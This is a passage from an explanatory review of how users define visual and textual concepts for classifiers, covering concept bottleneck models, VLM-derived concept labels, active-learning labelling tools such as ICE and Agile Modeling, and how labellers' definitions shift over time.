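Suppose an embedding contains only two numbers, the first of which rises with a golden crust and the second with paper wrapping. Real embeddings contain hundreds, none of which has an obvious meaning. The user's only pair is battered fish in newspaper, at (3, 3), and a salad on a plate, at (1, 1). With one image on each side, the widest gap lies along the line between them, so c points in the direction (1, 1). The fish scores (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 and the salad (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, so the boundary is halfway between, at 2.

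| Photograph | Embedding | Score with c = (1, 1) | Score with c = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battered fish in newspaper | (3, 3) | 3.0 | 3 |
| Salad on a plate | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Tempura on a plate | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Sandwich in paper | (1, 4) | 2.5 | 1 |

The detector now misses the tempura and wrongly labels the sandwich as fried, because frying and newspaper went together in the user's examples. If the user adds these two photographs with the right labels and runs the SVM again, the widest gap lies along the first number alone. The direction becomes (1, 0), and with the boundary still at 2, the detector classifies all four photographs correctly. These two well-chosen examples improved the detector more than another hundred pictures from the chip shop would have.

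Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, analyse this kind of failure. They assume that the concept means the same thing in both places but that the example images look unlike the images in the task. Borrowing a result from the theory of transferring models between datasets, they write

error on the task's images ≤ error on the example images + ½ × divergence + two further terms,

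and treat the further terms as constant or negligible. They estimate the divergence by training a simple classifier to tell the example images from the task's images. The more easily it does so, the larger the divergence. This takes no concept labels, so a tool could run the check by itself and warn the user. Since the formula sets only an upper limit, though, a large divergence makes a large error possible without proving that there is one.

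Someone still has to find the example images. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface for this called ConceptExtract. It cuts photographs into small patches and displays similar patches next to each other. The user marks some that show, say, a shadow and some that do not. A small network learns from these marks and gives every patch a confidence between 0 and 1, and active learning helps to pick the patches to mark next. Zhao and colleagues found it especially useful to label patches that the network had classified confidently but wrongly, like the sandwich above. Marking patches also identifies which part of a street scene is the shadow, which a label on the whole scene would not do. The intended users are developers looking for faults in their own models, although marking patches requires no knowledge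 of machine learning.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fix the directions and train a label predictor on the scores, using a weighted sum with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. They call the result a "post-hoc" CBM because it is made from an existing network. With eight dermatological concepts, such a CBM distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions nearly as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963, on a measure where 1 is perfect). A CBM with 170 concepts was much less accurate than its original network at sorting everyday photographs into 100 categories (52.0% against 70.1%). The researchers suspect that the concepts were too coarse for such fine categories.

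The paper also proposes a hybrid version that adds a second predictor working directly from the embedding. This raises the 52.0% to 68.0%, but the label no longer depends on the concepts alone.

### Comparing an image with a phrase

With a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, the user only has to type the concept's name. The embedding t of the phrase does the job of the direction learned from images, and the score is usually the cosine similarity

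score = (e · t) / (|e| |t|).

This is the same calculation that early zero-shot classifiers used, applied to a component concept instead of the target concept. Adding another concept takes a few keystrokes.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried this, taking their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". On the photographs in 100 categories, 527 phrases gave an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 52.0% for the concepts learned from example images. There were three times as many phrases as learned concepts, so this result doesn't show that phrases make better detectors.

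Label accuracy is a poor measure of detectors of any kind. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a CBM can reach competitive accuracy with directions drawn at random, which detect nothing a person could name. Enough random scores together preserve the information in the embedding, and the label predictor can use that information.

Several other CBMs rely on phrases. LaBo feeds the similarities between image and phrases straight into its label predictor, so it has to run CLIP on every new image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes how label-free CBMs are built. The builder computes the similarity between every training image and every phrase, then trains detectors on top of another network to reproduce those similarities, and no longer needs the phrases afterwards. "Label-free" refers only to the concepts, since the label predictor still needs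 images with final labels. OpenCBM, a later design, also gets its concepts from embedded phrases.

CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and it represents some phrases much better than others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it good at everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less reliable for specialist ones such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. This is a problem for dermatologists, whose concepts are mostly specialist. The score for a phrase also reflects how captions commonly use it. If the sushi chef means something different by "fresh", the method offers no way to correct the score except typing another phrase.

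The scores are also hard to interpret. A cosine similarity of 0.27, for example, is not a probability, and by itself it doesn't show whether the concept is present. To get a yes or no, the user has to set a cut-off for each concept, which again requires labelled examples.

### Asking a model whether the concept is present

The user can also phrase the concept as a yes-or-no question. A VLM receives the image and the question, and the score is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For text, a language model replaces the VLM, as in Lam and colleagues' sketching tool. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a recent form of this method called a typed decision model. A language model picks from a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a CBM whose concepts are the questions.

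A question can express the user's meaning more precisely than a one-word label. For example, "Is any part of this meal deep-fried, not counting garnish?" excludes pan-fried food and fried garnishes, which the label "fried" might include. Answering these questions takes a lot of computation, because the VLM must answer one for every concept in every image. The usual training set of 4,800 bird photographs with 112 concepts requires 537,600 answers. Builders therefore often collect the answers once, on the training images, and use them to train ordinary detectors of the first kind, which then run without a VLM.

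*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* does this with LLaVA-Phi3, a small open VLM. The prompt states the image's category, then asks whether the image contains the concept, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. If the VLM gives some other reply twice, the researchers record the concept as absent. Given the name of a bird species, the VLM can answer from associations learned in training, whether or not the feature is visible. In the paper's experiment on faces, the prompt states the celebrity's gender, which is what the CBM must later predict.

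The method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) extracts recurring patterns from a trained network. A language model that accepts images then names each pattern and labels a selection of images for it, so the user doesn't even name the concepts.

When a VLM's answers or similarity scores serve as training labels, the pattern of its mistakes matters more than their number. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random mistakes tend to cancel out, while the detector learns consistent ones. Suppose a VLM wrongly answers "no" for a random tenth of the fried dishes. A detector trained on thousands of its answers can still find roughly the right direction. If the VLM instead answers "yes" for every oven-baked fish in breadcrumbs, the detector will learn to detect breaded food instead of fried food, and collecting more of the VLM's answers won't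 correct this.

### Marking features in a table

In a table, each column already has a name, which makes a different kind of detector possible. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, consider health records that count how often each diagnosis or drug code appears for a patient. A clinician thinks in terms of "anxiety", but the record contains codes for generalized anxiety, lorazepam, alprazolam and many more. Labelling patients would mean reading their charts. Lage and Doshi-Velez have the user mark which codes belong to the concept:

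concept present = 1 if the counts of all marked codes add up to at least 1, otherwise 0.

The user starts each concept with one code. The program then proposes more codes one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. It chooses each proposal by estimating how much the code would improve the final prediction and how likely the user is to accept it, assuming that codes that often occur in the same records belong together. The user can reject a code even if it would improve the prediction. For example, adding "other insomnia" to the "anxiety" concept might help predict how a patient fares, but a clinician who does not think insomnia is anxiety can refuse it. An earlier study that Lage and Doshi-Velez cite found that people can judge a feature in a fraction of the time it takes to label a case.

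The user can read the resulting list of codes from top to bottom, which is not possible with an SVM on an embedding. The simplified rule is crude because it has no exceptions and one occurrence of any listed code is enough, so a single dose of lorazepam before an operation would mark a patient as anxious. The rule also needs columns with meaningful names, so it would not work on pixels.

Lage and Doshi-Velez report that marking features recovered the true concept definitions much more efficiently than labelling cases did. However, they simulated the user's feedback with a program that accepted or rejected proposals according to a known definition. A real clinician might be unsure about a feature such as lorazepam, or change her mind after reviewing dozens of codes.

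### How far automatic labels match human ones

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares the labels in existing datasets with those produced by three pretrained models: CLIP, LLaVA-Phi3 and Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. The datasets contain computer-drawn coloured shapes, celebrity faces and the birds described earlier. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts.

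| Source of the labels | Coloured shapes (42 concepts) | Faces (39) | Birds (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

For the CLIP row, the researchers needed yes-or-no labels, so they trained a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings for each concept. The results therefore differ somewhat from what a user would get by typing phrases.

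All three models do worst on plain coloured shapes, which are easy for people to label. The researchers suspect that the models can recognise the colours and shapes, but that their training data included few computer-drawn scenes like these. The researchers chose small models to limit computation, and larger VLMs have improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to what a VLM can recognise today. They do show that a model's agreement with people on one kind of image doesn't reliably predict its agreement on another, so a user with an unusual collection of images can't assume that published figures apply to it.

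### Why the bird labels mislead

The human labels behind the bird column describe species rather than individual photographs, so the column is less reassuring than it looks. As Bogani and colleagues note, a bird photographed from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even though its breast is not visible.

This rewards the wrong behaviour. A detector counts as wrong when it correctly finds no striped breast in the picture, but as right when it recognises the species from its back and infers the other features. Training on such labels teaches detectors to make that inference. LLaVA-Phi3 had an even easier task because its prompt named the species, so its precision of 0.92 may largely show that its knowledge of the species matches the dataset's description. Grounding DINO's figures are also somewhat suspect because they are much better for birds than for anything else.

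Skirzyński and colleagues looked at 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used this dataset, more than three times as many as used any other. They listed further problems, including annotator errors and subjective concepts, and found at least one problem in each of the ten most popular datasets. For their user study, Bogani and colleagues picked 20 photographs that clearly show all six of their concepts and checked the labels by hand. This protected participants from confusion, but the detectors had still learned from the dataset's own labels.

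### Adding a few human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, ask how much a small number of human labels can improve on a VLM. Their model, VH-CBM, takes only the embeddings from the VLM and ignores its opinion on the concepts. People label a few hundred images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to other images according to their distance in the embedding space. The influence of a labelled image at distance d is proportional to

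exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where the method learns the range ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ, the influence is 61% of its maximum. At three times that distance, it is about 1%. If no labelled image is near, the method reports that it is uncertain, and a person can then label what it is least sure about.

The table compares VH-CBM, which uses CLIP's embeddings, with three models that have no human concept labels. LaBo and the label-free CBM use phrases, and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO. The measure is the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". Because most concepts are absent from most images, a detector that always output "absent" would score around 0.45.

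| Model | Human concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | none | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | none | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | none | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary CBM | 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM | 340 images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary CBM | all images | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

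On the skin lesions, the three models without human labels do no better than a detector that always outputs "absent", as expected given CLIP's trouble with dermatological terms. With 340 labelled images, VH-CBM beats all three on every dataset, and on the skin lesions it matches an ordinary CBM trained on labels for all 7,000 training images. Its scores can also be read as probabilities, because predictions scored 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, while LaBo's scores are far from matching its accuracy in this way.

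The bird results again overstate how well the method works, since labels copied from a neighbour of the same species are bound to be correct. The results on shapes and skin lesions are better evidence. The Gaussian process is not always necessary, since a plain linear classifier trained on the same number of images did about as well on the faces and skin lesions when it used embeddings from a different pretrained model.

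Labelling 340 images is still a lot of work for one person building one classifier if the list of concepts is long. Labelling 340 bird photographs for all 112 concepts takes 38,080 judgements, more than Bogani and colleagues used for their six concepts. Labelling them for six concepts would take 2,040 judgements, or just under three hours at five seconds each.

### A test where the truth is known

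Skirzyński and colleagues avoid unreliable human labels by generating their images with a program. The images show cartoon robots of two types, which differ in features such as the shape of the head or feet. Because the program creates each robot, the researchers know every concept value and the rule that decides the type.

The researchers trained CBMs on the same 12 concepts with two sets of labels. With the true labels, an ordinary CBM identified 77.6% of the robots correctly. With labels from CLIP, which required no manual annotation, a label-free CBM identified 71.9%. The researchers then replaced every concept score with its true value, which should improve accuracy. It raised the first model's accuracy to 85.7% but lowered the second's to 53.6%, little better than chance. The scores learned from CLIP's labels had helped tell the robots apart, but not because they tracked the body parts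 they were named after. The researchers attributed the drop to leakage.

They also had a language model look at the images and correct the concept scores. It got about 80% of the concepts right, the same as the simulated human expert they compared it with. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, where it did no better than guessing. This concept most needed correcting, because the trained detectors could not recognise knees either. The expert's corrections gave 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, and the language model's gave 11%.

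## How the system chooses examples for the user to label

Someone building a classifier alone might label only a few hundred examples, so it matters which ones. The simplest choice is a random sample, but this works badly when the target concept is rare. Simard, Chickering and colleagues (2014) use the example of web pages that review books in *ICE*. If one page in 10,000 is a book review, and a classifier needs about 1,000 reviews to learn from, somebody has to label around ten million pages. At 1.7 seconds each, the typical pace of the volunteers in Stretcu and colleagues' study, labelling them would take about 4,700 hours. Modern embeddings reduce the number of examples a classifier needs, but finding even 50 reviews by random sampling would take about 500,000 labels.

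Most of the concepts Stretcu and colleagues studied apply to fewer than one image in 1,000. A user who rated 600 random images would find fewer than one positive example on average, and a classifier can't learn what gourmet tuna looks like from negative examples alone.

In active learning, the system chooses which examples the user labels instead of sampling them at random. It trains a model on the labels it has, applies the model to unlabelled examples, and asks the user to label those that should improve the model most. It then retrains and repeats. The first model needs some positive examples, which the user usually has to find by searching. Searching alone would leave gaps. Simard and colleagues point out that someone collecting recipe pages may forget whole cuisines. With active learning, she doesn't have to think of every kind of recipe, as long as she can recognise one when the system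 shows it to her.

### From Crayons to ICE

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a program that helps interface designers build software to find a hand or a laser spot in a camera picture. The designer paints a few pixels as "skin" and a few as "background". Within seconds, the program trains a classifier and colours the rest of the picture to show its predictions, and the designer paints over the mistakes. A companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), contrasts this process with classical machine learning, in which nobody corrects the model during training.

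Five users with brief training tried Crayons on four tasks, and all reached 98% agreement with hand-labelled pixels. The average time ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. The laser spot probably covered less than 2% of the picture, so a classifier that labelled every pixel "background" would also have reached 98%. Users who painted a little between checks of the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot.

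In Crayons, the user decides what to label. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from the same university, notes that the program gave no guidance on which pixels to label or when to stop, and tests seven active learning techniques that could provide it. Designers can manage without this guidance when they can see all the mistakes in one picture, but not when they would have to look through ten million photographs to find them.

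Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *CueFlik*, built active learning into a tool for re-ranking the results of web image searches. The user drags in images that fit a rule such as "product photo" and others that don't. CueFlik measures the distance from each new image to the nearest positive example, d₊, and to the nearest negative example, d₋. It is most uncertain about the images with the smallest value of

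|d₊ − d₋|.

Twelve people tried six versions of CueFlik's interface. Some versions showed images chosen by active learning, either in a separate panel or mixed in with the search results, but this did not measurably improve the rules. Participants did make better rules, from fewer examples and in less time, when they saw only the 50 best and 50 worst matches instead of the full ranking. Fogarty and colleagues suspect that the full ranking drew people's attention to the doubtful cases in the middle, where they kept adding odd examples that taught CueFlik irrelevant differences.

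The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from active learning. Still, it suggests that the examples a model classifies with the least confidence are not always good ones for a person to teach with. In a follow-up, *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, users picked better training examples with four new displays that gave an overview of the images.

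Microsoft's ICE (Interactive Classification and Extraction) handles datasets of 100 million examples or more. The user finds the first examples with a text search, then labels those the system proposes, and can search again at any time. ICE can choose examples to which the model already assigns a high probability of being positive, such as 0.7 to 0.8, because nearly everything else in the dataset has almost no chance of being positive. It also fills in the model's predicted labels, so the user only has to correct the wrong ones. Users can also define features, for example by listing words for "ingredients" and "utensils" to help detect cooking pages.

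An expert on the team for Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, used ICE to build a classifier that detects compliments such as "Cortana, you are great". This person had no expertise in machine learning and finished in 135 minutes. Microsoft used the classifier in the live service. Simard and colleagues describe its precision as high but give no figure. They give figures for three web-page classifiers that members of their own team built. The table compares the recall of these classifiers at 80% precision with that of classifiers trained on all the available labels.

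| Topic | Hours with ICE | Labels given | Recall with ICE | Recall with 330,398 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.9 | 767 | 90% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 5.4 | 588 | 31% | 50% |
| Video games | 2.6 | 406 | 43% | 82% |

For cooking, a classifier built with a few hundred labels did almost as well as one built with 330,398. The other two classifiers missed far more pages. The person who built the one for video games did not know that a "clan" is a group of players, so the word lists left that word out. Some of the gap may also exist because the test labels came from a public web directory. The builders could not see those labels and may have had a different idea of what counts as mathematics.

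### Agile Modeling, step by step

Stretcu and colleagues apply a similar loop to images. Their users only supply phrases and rate images. They don't need to define features, because pretrained embeddings already represent the images.

The user starts by typing phrases for what the concept includes and for things that are easily confused with it. For "gourmet tuna", the participant typed "tuna sushi", "seared tuna" and "tuna sashimi" as positive phrases, and "canned tuna", "tuna sandwich", "tuna fish" and "tuna fishing" as negative ones. The system adds the concept's name to the positive list. It then retrieves the 100 images whose embeddings are closest to each phrase, up to 800 images for these eight phrases, and randomly picks 100 of them for the user to rate.

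The system uses the phrases only to find images, and the user labels them. If a search for the negative phrase "tuna sandwich" turns up a sandwich that the user considers gourmet, she can rate it as positive. The negative phrases are meant to find near misses, which are more useful for training the classifier than unrelated images, such as pictures of bicycles.

The user sees one image at a time and marks it positive or negative. The system then trains a small neural network on the embeddings of the rated images and does not change the large pretrained model that produced them. The first network has one hidden layer of 16 units, because a larger one could easily overfit 100 examples. Later networks have three layers of 128 units.

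The system also adds 500,000 random images, automatically labelled as negative, so that the classifier doesn't mistakenly detect tuna in unrelated images. For a concept that applies to fewer than one image in 1,000, fewer than about 500 of these labels should be wrong. To keep the random images from outweighing the user's ratings, the system adjusts the mix so that her positive examples make up half of the training data, her negative ones a quarter and the random images a quarter.

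It then applies the network to millions of unlabelled images and chooses the next 100 by margin sampling. For an image x, the margin is

margin(x) = P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x),

where ŷ₁ is the label that the model considers most likely and ŷ₂ the second most likely. With only two labels, this equals |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that the image is positive. The margin is 0 when the model is undecided and 1 when it is certain, and the system picks the images with the smallest margins. Here is how it would rank three images, with invented probabilities:

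| Image | Probability of "gourmet tuna" | Probability of "not gourmet tuna" | Margin | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna salad with avocado | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Tuna sandwich on a slate | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Seared tuna steak | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 3 |

If the user could rate only one of these, the system would show her the salad. Now suppose she is a chef who would reject the steak as overcooked. The model is wrong about the steak, but margin sampling is unlikely to show it to her because the model is confident in its prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that labelling such confident errors was especially useful.

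Stretcu and colleagues also tried a method that would catch some of these errors. When the user has so far rated more images positive than negative, it uses margin sampling. Otherwise, it selects the images with the highest scores. On average it did no better than margin sampling alone, so they kept the simpler method.

After the user has rated the new images, the system retrains the network on all the labels so far. Participants completed five of these rounds after the initial 100 ratings, for 600 ratings in total. On average, rating 100 images took 2 minutes 49 seconds, training took 23 seconds, and searching ten million images for uncertain ones took 59 seconds. Six sets of ratings, six training runs and five searches add up to about 24 minutes. This total excludes the time spent thinking of phrases. It also excludes long pauses, because the researchers based the rating time on each user's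 median time per image.

### What the ratings achieved

Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept, such as "pie chart" or "healthy dish". The concepts came from a survey of practitioners, so the volunteers were not building classifiers for their own needs. They did no machine-learning engineering during the study, but they may have had training in it.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every cut-off. Lowering a classifier's cut-off finds more of the true cases (higher recall) but usually lets in more false positives (lower precision). A perfect classifier has an area of 1. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of positive images in the test set, which averaged 0.44 here.

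Stretcu and colleagues report that the users' classifiers beat the zero-shot baseline by at least 3% after five minutes and by 16% after 24 minutes. They do not say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. They tested two pretrained models, CLIP and ALIGN. With CLIP, the zero-shot classifiers averaged 0.55 and the users' final classifiers averaged 0.68, a gain of 13 points, or 24% in relative terms. Neither figure matches the reported 16%, so the 16% probably refers to ALIGN.

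The five-minute result also seems to apply only to ALIGN. With CLIP, the classifier trained on the first 100 ratings was worse than the zero-shot baseline, and the next classifier would take more than seven minutes by the timings above. For both models, performance rose quickly over the first three rounds of active learning and then began to level off.

For the same number of ratings, rounds of 50 images worked better than rounds of 100 or 200, much as Crayons users did better when they checked their results often. But smaller rounds mean more waiting while the system retrains, so the researchers chose 100.

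They repeated the experiment on 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the existing labels in place of a user's ratings. The classifiers again improved on the zero-shot baseline, by 20%. This suggests the method works for many kinds of object, but it does not show whether a classifier can learn one person's meaning, because no user was involved.

A random test set would have contained almost no positive examples, so the researchers sorted the images into ten bands by each model's score and took 20 from each band. Results on this test set are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show what share of detections would be correct in a large collection where fewer than one image in 1,000 is positive.

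The same volunteers also labelled the test images, an average of 669 per concept. At 1.7 seconds each, that is 19 minutes on top of the 24. Anyone who wants to know how well their classifier works would also have to label some test images.

### Users compared with crowd workers

To test whether it matters who labels the images, Stretcu and colleagues also had crowd workers rate images for the same concepts. The workers received a description and examples from the user, including difficult cases the user had noticed while labelling. Three workers rated each image, and the researchers took the majority vote.

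They called the seven concepts with the lowest zero-shot scores "hard" and the other seven "easy". *Modeling Collaborator* gives the results for individual concepts, again as the area under the precision-recall curve. All the classifiers in the table used CLIP's embeddings and were tested against the user's own labels.

| Concept | User, 600 images | Crowd, 600 images | Crowd, 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
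| Astronaut | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Block tower | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Gourmet tuna | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Hand pointing | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Healthy dish | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Home fragrance | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Stop sign | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Average of hard concepts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of easy concepts | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

On the hard concepts, the user-trained classifiers did better on average than the crowd-trained ones, even when the crowd labelled five times as many images. With 3,000 images, however, the crowd-trained classifiers did better on "hand pointing" and "home fragrance", and with 600 they roughly matched the user-trained ones on "gourmet tuna", the researchers' example of a subjective concept.

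Giving the crowd more images to label improved the results for easy concepts but worsened them for hard ones. Crowd workers may have consistently interpreted concepts differently from the user, in which case more labels would move the classifier closer to the crowd's interpretation. The stop-sign results fit this explanation, since that user excluded drawings and posters. But most of the drop comes from "block tower" and "gourmet tuna", so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

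The division into hard and easy concepts is also questionable, because zero-shot scores depend on the share of positive images in the test set. That share averaged 0.36 for the hard concepts and 0.52 for the easy ones. In both groups, the zero-shot classifiers scored only about 0.11 higher than random scoring would. The "hard" concepts may therefore be no more subjective than the easy ones, and two of them, "astronaut" and "block tower", don't sound especially subjective. Comparisons within each row of the table are unaffected, because all three classifiers were tested on the same images.

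A high score in this table means that a classifier agrees with one particular user. Each concept had only one user, so the study can't separate the effect of the concept from that of the person. Another volunteer's idea of a healthy dish might have been closer to the crowd's. The results do suggest that for some concepts, such as "stop sign" and "healthy dish", a written description with examples did not fully convey what the user meant.

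Crowd labels can still help once the user's own labels have established what the classifier should detect. When the researchers added 500 crowd-rated images after a user's five rounds of active learning, the classifiers improved further on average.

### What newer models have changed

Switching from CLIP to ALIGN raised the average score of the users' final classifiers from 0.68 to 0.76, with no extra work from the users. That gain is more than half of what 600 ratings had added to CLIP's zero-shot score. Both models date from 2021, so today's embeddings would probably give better results with fewer ratings.

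Newer models can also do much of the labelling. In *Modeling Collaborator*, large models write the search phrases and label the images, including those that active learning selects. The system trains a small network on these labels and gives it to the user, and this network takes much less computation to run than the large models. The user labels only 100 images, which the system uses to choose the best of six labelling strategies for the user's concept.

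With about 3,000 automatically labelled images per concept, these classifiers averaged 0.60 on the hard concepts, the same as the user-trained ones. On the easy concepts they averaged 0.73, and the user-trained ones averaged 0.76. The averages on the hard concepts are equal only because of "hand pointing", where the automatic labels scored 0.81 and the user's 0.50. Without that concept, the averages are 0.56 for automatic labels and 0.61 for the user's. The user's labels still scored higher on "healthy dish" (0.59 against 0.53) and "stop sign" (0.70 against 0.64).

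Better labels can't fix every error, because the small network can only use the information in the embeddings. *Modeling Collaborator* reports that CLIP's embeddings capture the general idea of a stop sign but do not easily distinguish a real one from a picture of one, which was the distinction that mattered to the user.

Active learning remains useful with large language models. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, use it at Google Ads to select examples for fine-tuning language models to detect unsafe advertisements, because accurate labels for such content are difficult and expensive to obtain. A system that uses a written definition as its classifier can also select examples by their meaning, whereas margin sampling uses only the model's probabilities. *Agile Deliberation* selects borderline examples by meaning, and prompts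 a vision-language model with the user's definition instead of training a small network.

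## How definitions change while people label

People often label the same image differently from one week to the next, although active learning assumes that they won't. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call changes in a person's idea of the target concept "concept evolution" and warn that they can make labels inconsistent. Someone labelling "healthy food" might accept a Caesar salad early on because it is a salad, then start rejecting similar salads forty images later, after seeing several plates covered in dressing. She meant both labels when she gave them, but the classifier now has to learn from similar images with opposite labels and has no information that her later decision replaced the earlier one.

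*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk that covers this work, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so about 37 pages changed. Six of the nine changed more labels in one direction than in the other, a statistically significant difference on a test of symmetry. Slips of attention should go both ways about equally often, so someone who changes 27 pages from "yes" to "no" and only ten from "no" to "yes" has probably become stricter. The experts' knowledge of how models learn from labels didn't prevent the problem.

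Contradictory labels do more harm in a small dataset, where each label counts for more. Active learning may also produce more of them, because it picks images near the classifier's decision boundary, and people are most likely to change their minds about those images.

### Sorting examples into named groups

Ordinary labelling tools offer two piles, such as "cat" and "not cat". Kulesza and colleagues' structured labelling also lets the user create and name groups inside each pile. Amershi's example starts with groups for "definitely cat" and "definitely not cat", and then the user comes across a poster of a cat. She can put it in a new group tagged "cat poster" and add later posters there before deciding whether posters count. The tag also reminds her what she did with the last poster. She can move, merge or split groups at any time. If she decides against posters, she moves the whole group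 to the other pile, much as Simard and colleagues' gardening expert could remove all botanical gardens at once.

A second version of the tool recommends a group for each new item. *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, a patent on the technique, describes a program that can compare the new item with those already in a group, for example by cosine similarity, and suggest the group if they are close. The program can also propose a description for a group, taken from search terms associated with the pages in it.

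According to Amershi, people who used structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often, labelled more consistently and preferred it to the traditional method. Revising let them bring early labels into line with later decisions. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar result for CueFlik, the image search tool. Users who could undo steps, remove labels and return to earlier models built better final models in the same amount of time. One participant said that working without these options "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

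A worse reason to change a definition is that the classifier seems unable to learn the original one. Amershi and colleagues mention students who used a program called Wekinator to build musical instruments controlled by gestures. Some of them adjusted their goals to what the program seemed able to learn. This does little harm in a music class, but if a content moderator did the same, her classifier would miss some of the images she had set out to catch, even though her labels were consistent and the classifier predicted them accurately.

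*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses disagreement among crowd workers to find groups of ambiguous items. The person who needs the labels decides afterwards where each group belongs.

### How professional moderators settle a definition

Structured labelling helps with doubtful examples once they turn up, but content moderators, who decide which images a platform should restrict, go looking for them. Agile Deliberation reports a study of 20 definitions written by professional moderators, along with the discussion threads, and hour-long interviews with five moderators. Each moderator spent the first half hour defining a new visual concept while thinking aloud.

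The moderators usually began with clear examples of what the concept included and excluded. For "beautiful images", they might include city parks and exclude factories. Then they searched for borderline examples that their current definition didn't settle. One was an industrial site that had become a park, which made them consider how to treat mixed scenes in general.

They found the first step fairly easy and the second slow and often frustrating. Searching for similar images mostly returned pictures that looked alike but weren't borderline cases. Language models could suggest what to search for, but their suggestions took little account of how messy real images are. Many of the useful cases were cropped, blurred, partly hidden or set against a cluttered background.

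### Writing the first definition

*Agile Deliberation* turns this practice into a tool with two stages. In the first, a language model splits the target concept into at most three conditions that can be judged separately. For instance, "before-and-after achievements" requires both a before-and-after layout and an achievement. The model then proposes component concepts and shows sample images to help the user decide whether to include, exclude or drop each one.

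The paper gives an example of a definition of "healthy food" at the end of this stage. Two kinds of image count:

- prepared dishes made mainly of healthy ingredients, such as salads, grain bowls or grilled fish with vegetables
- healthy drinks, such as smoothies, freshly squeezed juice or water with fruit in it

Three kinds do not:

- processed foods such as pizza, mayonnaise or whipped cream
- farming scenes, raw ingredients and uncooked meat
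- scenes in which food is not the main subject, such as people cooking or shopping

An image qualifies if it fits at least one of the included kinds and none of the excluded ones. The definition is also the prompt for a vision-language model, which rates each image from 1 to 5, so rewriting a sentence changes how the model rates every later image.

### Finding images that the definition leaves undecided

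In the second stage, the tool looks for borderline images and shows them to the user in batches of about five.

A language model reads the definition and writes search phrases for doubtful cases, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". Each phrase retrieves 50 to 100 images from the user's collection. The tool removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters of images that look alike. It then gives each cluster a score:

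score = 0.5 × mistakes + 0.3 × comments + 0.15 × unseen images + 0.05 × spread of ratings.

"Mistakes" is the share of the cluster's images shown so far on which the user said the model was wrong, and "comments" is the share she commented on. The third term is higher when the cluster has many images she has not seen, and the last is higher when her ratings within the cluster vary. Suppose she said the model was wrong about half of the creamy salads and commented on 40% of them. These two terms alone give the cluster 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.37. A cluster of fruit bowls with no mistakes and no comments can score only on the last two terms, so the creamy salads come up again first.

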